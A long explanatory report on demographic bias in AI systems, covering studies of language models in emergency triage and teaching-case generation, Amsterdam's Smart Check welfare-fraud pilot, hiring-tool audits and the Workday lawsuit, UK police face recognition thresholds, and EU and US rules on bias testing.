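Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income, and recommended no further tests more often for those described as low-income. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups.

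These effects vary widely in size. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 500 cases and 23 groups. Across the nine models, labelling a patient Black, Native American, homeless or transgender raised the share of "urgent" answers by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. For mental health assessment, one of the four questions, the increases for gay, bisexual, transgender and homeless patients ranged from 2.5 to 32 points, so most of the bias in this test was in that question.

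One of the cases was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment if the patient was gay, bisexual or transgender, but not if the record gave no background. The two doctors who reviewed such cases saw no clinical reason for an assessment. At least five models also recommended one if the patient was heterosexual. Doctors don't normally record a patient's sexuality in a note about a strained back, so a model may treat any mention of it as relevant. Comparing each group only with a blank record mixes this effect with bias against the group. Comparing LGBTQIA+ patients with heterosexual patients separates the two, and LGBTQIA+ patients still got the recommendation about 32% more often.

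Another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote the 500 cases, and doctors checked 200 of them. The team didn't repeat the prompts to measure random variation, and it didn't try other wordings. The figures are for models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Stigmatising details in real records

A counterfactual test shows whether a detail changes a model's answer, but not which answer is better. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas addressed this by using emergency department records of patients whose later course was known, as described in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). The records came from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts. The team paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later got worse.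 Three open-source language models were asked which patient in each pair should come first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three did much better than chance at picking the patient who later got worse.

The team then added a single detail to the record of the patient who would soon deteriorate. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the model switch priority to the other, lower-risk patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label caused such switches in every model and at both hospitals.

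Stigmatising phrases also caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful switches than neutral ones. However, the paired phrases don't always describe the same facts. One pair was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day is in a different medical situation from one on stable treatment, so the comparison measures the effect of content as well as tone. Even so, the difference doesn't obviously justify rating the patient who used heroin as less urgent.

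It is less clear whether the models were wrong to use the frequent-visitor label at all. If frequent visitors deteriorated less often than other patients who looked equally ill, even an excellent predictor would sometimes rank a frequent visitor too low. The researchers added the labels themselves, so the outcomes can't show how well such labels predict deterioration in real patients.

Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful switches. This could still be consistent with Omar's results, because a switch is harmful only if the patient who got worse loses priority. If a model treats Black patients as slightly more urgent, adding "Black" to that patient's record would tend to make the right choice more likely, so a count of harmful switches wouldn't show the bias.

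### Teams of models

Developers increasingly build clinical systems in which several language models discuss a case before giving an answer. They hope the models will correct one another's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether this discussion corrects bias, using 120 real emergency cases and five openly available models.

Each team had five copies of one model, called agents. They worked as follows:

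1. Each agent read the case and answered alone.
2. Over two rounds, the agents saw one another's decisions and could revise their own.
3. A final call to the model, in the role of the senior doctor, read the five decisions and committed the team to one.

The researchers used four arrangements to vary whose answers each agent saw. In the first, every agent saw all the others' answers. In a ring, each saw the answers of two neighbours, and in a chain, each saw only those of the agent before it. In the fourth, one agent at a hub saw everyone's answers and the others saw only the hub's. The researchers tested five models in each arrangement and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

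The middle columns of the table show the agents' answers before any discussion. Each reading is the median of five answers. The last column shows how many levels more urgent the team's decision was, on average, when the record listed the patient as Black instead of white. A gap of 0.05 means that a net five in every 100 patients moved up one level.

| Model | Readings in which race changed the triage level | Black version more urgent : White version more urgent | Gap in team decisions, by arrangement |
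|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 : 25 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 : 26 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 : 24 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 : 26 | 0.025 to 0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 : 11 | 0.039 to 0.061 |

Some of the changed readings are noise. Subtracting the changes in one direction from those in the other leaves a net shift towards greater urgency for the Black version in 2.6% to 7.0% of readings. This shift is small but very consistent. The Black version came out more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 team runs, and there was no difference in the other three.

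The case of the man with the fever shows how this happens. All five agents put the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three agents chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. Each team ended in complete agreement, but their final ratings were one level apart. Nobody reading either record alone would notice a problem, which is why Wang and colleagues call the effect "disparity laundering". A team can average out errors that differ from agent to agent, but not an error that most of the agents share.

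Wang and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that every model has some arrangement that amplifies the bias. The four arrangements are identical until discussion starts, yet Mistral's gap before discussion ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across them. Chance alone must have produced that range, which is wider than most of the differences the paper attributes to the arrangement. Averaged over all 20 kinds of team, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion, so discussion seems to have had no effect on the bias.

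A team of five different models did somewhat better. Its gap fell from 0.044 to 0.017, and its triage levels were closer to the hospital's than those of any other team in the study. This result is promising but preliminary, because it comes from only three runs.

### Fixes that failed and one that worked

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the final call that race must not influence the decision. In another version, they removed every race word from the final call's case text. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 levels, and some gaps widened slightly. By that stage, the bias was already in the numbers the agents had passed on. If an agent read the word "Black" and gave a "2", that number still reflects the word's effect after the word is removed.

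Reading the models' explanations doesn't reveal the bias either. When the researchers had two of the models write out their reasons, the teams' decisions differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. None of the 1,983 explanations for those decisions mentioned race.

Next they warned every agent about stereotypes and asked it to decide as it would for any other patient. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team. For Phi-4, the average gap rose from 0.033 to 0.078. The paper doesn't establish why. Perhaps a warning about racial disparities makes the model give more weight to a word that would otherwise have had little effect on its decision.

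Earlier findings on prompts were more encouraging. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that prompt engineering showed promise. Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment only when the record gave the patient's background. It withdrew 20 of the 30 recommendations it had openly justified by the patient's group, but only 4 of the other 10. However, the test used known errors, and a clinician who sees a single answer doesn't know whether it is one. Challenging a model may also lead it to withdraw correct recommendations.

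Giving each of the five agents a different version of the same patient (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unspecified) reduced bias when every agent saw all the others' answers. The gap between the agent reading the Black version and the one reading the White version was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's gap. In the chain, where the agents' views never fully mixed, the gap remained in two models and widened in three.

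The figure of 94% describes only disagreement inside the team. The team's final decision can't depend on the patient's stated race, because the agents read the same five versions whoever the patient is. Removing race from the text before any agent reads it has the same property and is much simpler. Wang and colleagues also tried this, and it was about as accurate as the team. It also avoids the 16 calls to the model that the team needs for each patient, with five agents, two rounds of discussion and a final decision.

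Wang and colleagues argue that the mixed team would still be useful when other details in a record hint at race. But the five versions differ only in the stated label, so any such hint would be the same in all of them. To cancel it, someone would have to know which details hint at race and vary those across the versions too.

### Harm, benefit or correction

Although the models failed the counterfactual test, they did well on another measure of fairness, equal accuracy. For 60 of the cases, the researchers could compare the models' triage levels with those the hospital had recorded. The average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.034 levels for any model.

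The two results are consistent. The models' answers were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, so a shift of about 0.04 levels is barely noticeable. Most of the models also tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating a few Black patients as more urgent brought their ratings slightly closer to the recorded levels. The overall errors are a bigger concern for a hospital considering one of these models. In teams where every agent saw the others, the decision was at least two levels less urgent than the hospital's for 8% to 30% of patients, depending on the model.

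It is less obvious whether the extra urgency wrongs anyone. Wang and colleagues call it a harm because emergency departments have limited staff, so moving some patients up makes others wait, and because unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks of their own. They also object on principle to care that depends on who patients are rather than what they need.

A Black patient whom the model would otherwise have rated too low might see a higher rating as a benefit, while others might call it a correction. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, cites a matched comparison in which staff gave African American patients less urgent triage levels and longer waits than white patients. It also cites research in which white medical students and residents who held false beliefs about Black patients rated those patients' pain lower. If staff understate Black patients'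 symptoms in their notes, two identical notes may describe patients who are not equally ill. Similarly, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom the cost-based tool gave the same score. A model that allowed for this would fail the counterfactual test, because it would rate identical notes differently by race, but it would be more accurate about patients' real condition.

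That is a serious objection to treating the counterfactual test as conclusive, but there is little sign that these models make such an allowance. In nearly every kind of team, the Hispanic and Asian versions were also rated more urgent than the White one, which looks more like a general response to minority labels than a correction for the way hospitals treat Black patients. The recorded triage levels can't settle the question, because the staff who assigned them may have been biased too. Patients' later outcomes could, and a good way to test this would be a version of the UT Southwestern design that also counted *helpful* switches. The gap can accurately be called "demographic bias", but the data don't yet show whether it is unfair.

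### Stereotyped patients in generated text

Language models can also cause representational harm when they write medical text that isn't used to make decisions about patients, such as practice cases for students. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe a typical patient with each of 18 diagnoses, 50 times per diagnosis. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, 49 of the 50 patients were Black women. For rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis, which are more common in women, all 100 patients were women. A student who learned from these cases might be slow to suspect sarcoidosis in a white man.

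If 60% of people with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most likely patient will describe a woman every time. A set of 100 cases will then contain 100 women instead of 60. Each case is reasonable on its own, so the distortion is visible only in the set as a whole.

The same associations appeared when GPT-4 made diagnoses. Zack and colleagues gave it a teaching case about a sexually active teenager with a sore throat. The expected diagnosis was glandular fever, which GPT-4 ranked first for every white patient but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Across 19 teaching cases, it also recommended advanced scans less often for Black patients than for white ones. Wang and colleagues found a slight bias in the opposite direction, towards more scans for Black patients, so a hospital can't infer the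 direction of its model's bias from studies of a different model.

Newer models haven't reliably improved on this. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models wrote 36,000 cases for the same 18 diagnoses. The table counts the diagnoses for which a group's share of the cases differed by more than 20 percentage points from its share of real American patients.

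| Model | Diagnoses with a distorted share for at least one race | Diagnoses with a distorted share of men and women | Typical excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The figures for GPT-4 come from the earlier study, which used somewhat different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases. The model wrote that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and selected a patient from that group, without accounting for *how much* more prevalent it was. Writing out its reasoning may therefore have strengthened the stereotype. Both models came out in early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

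The pattern extends beyond American groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of its teaching cases. Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

Docking and colleagues suggest telling the model to match the real distribution of patients, or showing it the cases it has already written so that it varies the next one. They didn't test either idea. A teacher could also draw each patient's age, sex and race at random from published statistics and ask the model to write only the rest of the case. That would correct the proportions, though the teacher would still have to check whether the model gives Black and white patients different jobs, habits and personalities.

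## Bias in welfare, hiring and face recognition systems

Patients whom a triage model rates as more urgent usually get more care, while applicants whom a welfare office flags face an investigation. A higher flag rate can therefore help a group in one system and harm it in another, so welfare offices, employers and police forces tend to measure bias differently from hospitals.

### How Amsterdam designed a fraud check

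The Dutch government used a fraud algorithm to draw up risk profiles for childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better with Smart Check, a tool it had begun designing in 2019. The city later gave the tool's code and documents to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents their findings.

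Normally a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening and flag fewer people, while catching a larger proportion of the applications with real errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

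The model scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff trace each score back to individual facts.

The target was chosen less carefully. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

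### The fairness measure the city chose

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the last row because it thought that row put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

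The chosen measure has a weakness when base rates differ. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the others. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would pass the city's test, but an applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 26% chance of being flagged if Dutch and 35% if not. The two measures differ less if nearly all applications are in order, as the low rate of flags by caseworkers suggests. The labels may also reflect the prejudices of past caseworkers, in which case part of the difference in base rates is not real.

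### Objections from claimants

City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Its members objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, and to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. They said about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop the project because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

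The designers removed age and several other variables in response, but continued the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. The council mainly objected to using an algorithm for this purpose at all, and no improvement to the model could have met that objection. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal, and he may be right.

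Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that correcting the model for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

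The developers then reweighted the training records so that errors by applicants with a non-Western nationality counted less and errors by other applicants counted more. The change almost closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups on the test data. The gap between parents and other applicants widened, but the city hadn't checked for that.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. The threshold was probably part of the reason. It suited the training data, where errors were much more common than among real applicants, so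 it flagged too many people. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of false positives is better documented because they published the underlying counts, although the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures when it reran the analysis for them.

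The two accounts are easier to reconcile on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is 22% more women than men, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The city would have needed roughly 6,000 applications to detect such a gap reliably.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have supplied that many. It would also have meant more needless investigations of people because of a model that had shown no clear benefit. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

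Amsterdam had done most of what experts on responsible AI recommend, but each step had limits. The city corrected for bias on one characteristic, using one measure and one set of past applications. The good results did not carry over to new applicants, a problem the chest X-ray models also had. The consultation changed the list of variables but could not change the decision to go ahead. The live pilot did expose the problem before the city adopted the tool permanently.

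The decision also sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a choice. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the old process.

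### Hiring and the four-fifths rule

An employer's tool usually selects people for something they want, such as an interview, so the usual complaint is that it selects too few people from some group. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for this, which divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. A result below four-fifths, or 0.8, counts as evidence of adverse impact.

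Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 33 of the women (22%). The ratio of the two rates is 22/30 = 0.73, which is below 0.8, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. It would pass if it shortlisted three more women, because 36 out of 150 is 24%, and 24/30 = 0.8.

The four-fifths rule is a looser version of equal flag rates, which Chouldechova considered well suited to hiring. Employers can apply it without knowing who would have done the job well, which they never find out for rejected applicants. But the rule ignores sample size. If a firm shortlists 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of 0.6 fails the rule, though chance could easily explain the difference. If a large firm shortlists 5,000 of 50,000 men and 4,250 of 50,000 women, the ratio of 0.85 passes, though chance can't plausibly explain the difference of 750. If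 a hiring process has three stages, each with a ratio of 0.85, the overall ratio is 0.85³ = 0.61, which an employer who checks only the software at the first stage would miss.

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools without a bias audit. An independent auditor calculates the same kind of ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. For a tool that scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scorers. If 50% of men and 48% of women score above the median, the ratio is 0.96, but women could still be only five of the 50 top scorers invited to interview.

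The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and go on using the tool. It doesn't require audits to check for bias by age or disability, or any evidence that the scores predict good work. Employers also judge for themselves whether their tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and an outsider can't tell which.

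### Language models that read CVs

Researchers can test a CV screener more directly by changing only the applicant's name, which is a form of the counterfactual test. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this with several commercial and open language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In simple test prompts, an instruction to avoid discrimination seemed to prevent bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

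A 12-percentage-point gap in selection rates can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on how selective the employer is. Rates of 90% and 78% give a ratio of 0.87, which passes, while rates of 30% and 18% give 0.6, which fails.

An earlier study, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), found a different pattern. It tested models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with women in only 11%. The two studies used different kinds of model and different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. An employer can't tell from either one which groups its own software disadvantages.

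### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the supplier of such software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring system. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly let Workday do part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates.

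In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over who had been turned down since September 2020. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. To win, the applicants would have to separate the effect of Workday's recommendations from the effect of each employer's own criteria. New York's audits would help them little because those audits don't cover age.

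### Face recognition before the British test

The best-known study of bias in face analysis is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They had three commercial programs classify members of parliament from African and European countries as male or female, using 1,270 photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies later released much more accurate versions. The study did not test whether a program can recognise a particular person, which is what police use face recognition for.

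NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. False matches, in which a program mistakes two people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. Most algorithms produced more of them for people from Africa and East Asia than for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no measurable gap in false matches between groups. NIST now updates its results as developers submit new versions. Because algorithms differ so much, a police force needs test results for the one it uses.

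### The test of the British police database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs to identify people in images from CCTV, phones or doorbell cameras. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A face recognition algorithm returns a list of similar faces. A trained operator compares them with the original image, and an investigating officer then reviews any match.

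The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025). It compared photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, with a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups. In some searches the database also held a second photograph of the volunteer, so the testers could count how often the algorithm found it. In the other searches the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so any face the algorithm returned was a false match. The table gives the share of these other searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

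| Person in the searched photograph | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| *Correct match found, all groups* | *97.4%* | *99.0%* | *99.5%* | *99.8%* |

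At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women, 0.1% of roughly 800 searches, represents about one false match. The difference between the two rates, almost 10 percentage points, is much too large to be due to chance. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the difference grows to 57 points, so someone who looked only at the ratio would think that lowering the threshold had made the system fairer.

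At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm made no false matches in any group, but it was still biased in how often it missed correct matches. It found the correct match for 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers.

A false match can make a suspect of someone in the database who only looks like the person in the searched photograph. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if the searched photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the wrong top candidates but only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would be 29% of the wrong top candidates and 69% of the arrests.

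These rates don't transfer directly to police work. The real database is about 100 times larger, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike, and it doesn't contain equal numbers from each group. Real images are also often worse than the volunteers' photographs.

### What the police did about the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number of searches with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council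 reversed the decision the next month.

The complaint has some merit, because blurred CCTV images tend to get lower similarity scores even when the match is correct, so a high threshold may lose many more true matches in practice than in the laboratory. But the 56% also includes searches that returned only the wrong people. The council's reported figures don't show how many of the lost leads would have identified the right person, which one would need to know to judge the decision.

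The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that when a person is in the database, the algorithm finds them in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have heard of the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant differences between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police reissued their training and guidance on checking matches by eye.

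Those human checks are the main protection for a person who resembles a suspect. They are hardest to do well when the algorithm picks the wrong person, because it has selected the most similar faces among millions. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 report, which found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further evidence. The inspectors also found that officers had relied too heavily on the results in a few cases, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Police had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should not be in the database could be falsely matched.

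A week earlier, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government had promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

### How these cases differ from medicine

The patients a sepsis model misses usually suffer most from its mistakes, so its sensitivity in each group matters a great deal. Amsterdam and the British police had more reason to count people wrongly flagged. The same data can also serve a different purpose. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. A wrong flag from that system might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit, and the city would need to worry about which groups the algorithm overlooked.

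It is also harder outside medicine to find out whether a system was right. If a model misses a case of sepsis, the patient will often become visibly ill, and the hospital can count the case. A welfare office that investigates only flagged applications cannot tell how many errors it missed; it would have to investigate a random sample as well. An employer sees only the performance of the people it hired. Police officers can dismiss a wrong match from a face recognition search without recording the mistake. By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database searches, but nobody knew how many people they had questioned after a false match. The laboratory could measure the errors because it knew who its volunteers were, just as researchers could measure the errors of pulse oximeters because they had taken arterial blood samples.

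A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for another test or another doctor, but the patients whom the cost-based tool passed over for extra care probably never knew it had scored them. People subject to the other systems routinely face the same problem. A rejected job applicant seldom learns what part software played, and someone whose custody photograph appears in a list of possible matches may never hear about it. Even a formal right to appeal may not win people's trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which the prospect of this right raised their trust in AI decisions only slightly and left most of their opposition in place.

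## What regulators require developers and hospitals to test and record

Most people scored by these systems can't check the scores for bias, so it matters who has a legal duty to check. The European Union and the United States give parts of that job to developers and hospitals. Some of the rules don't apply yet, and one is only a draft. None sets a maximum gap between groups or prescribes a single measure of fairness.

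| Rule | Who it addresses | What it asks for on bias | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 and technical file | Developers | Examine data for bias, reduce it, record accuracy by group | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | Developers and users | Permits the use of sensitive data to find bias | Applies since July 2026 |
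| FDA draft guidance | Makers of medical devices | Report results by subgroup | Draft, not binding |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals and others with federal health funding | Look for tools that use race, sex and similar traits, and reduce the risk of discrimination | Binding in full since May 2025 |
| Certification rule for health record software | Software companies | Show users how the company checked a model for fairness | Binding since January 2025, with a proposal to remove it |

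### What the EU will require of developers

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act contains the Act's main duty on bias and covers the data used to train and test high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative", suit the setting where the system will be used and, as far as possible, be complete and free of errors.

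These duties cover several faults described earlier. Developers have to consider what their data are supposed to measure, so the makers of the extra-care tool would have had to defend using medical costs as a measure of need. Article 10 also specifically covers systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as one that directs a health service's check-ups to the districts where the service has already found the most disease.

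Words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave a lot to judgement. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 photographs used to develop a skin cancer program show dark skin. The developer could argue that 5% matches the share of dark-skinned people in the country. An inspector could reply that 50 photographs are too few to train or test on. The inspector probably has the better case, because Article 10 requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. But it doesn't specify how many photographs would be enough.

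Developers must also write a technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it has to include:

- what the system is designed to optimise, and the assumptions behind the main design choices
- where the data came from and how people labelled them
- the measures used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts, with signed and dated test reports
- the system's accuracy for specific groups as well as overall
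- foreseeable sources of discrimination
- why the chosen performance measures suit the system
- any trade-offs made in order to meet the Act's requirements.

A developer who equalises sensitivity between men and women and accepts unequal positive predictive values would therefore have to explain that choice. The explanation goes to regulators and certification bodies, but the Act doesn't require the developer to publish it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million. Many makers of medical AI are probably small enough to qualify.

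Some organisations will also have to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk AI system. This applies, for example, to a public body that plans to use AI to check benefit claims or sort emergency patients. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for these assessments. The duty covers uses listed in the Act, but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product.

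### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law generally forbids the processing of "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. A developer who wants to compare error rates between ethnic groups therefore needs an exception. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act, provides one in a new Article 4a. It allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

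1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
2. The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date methods, such as replacing names with codes.
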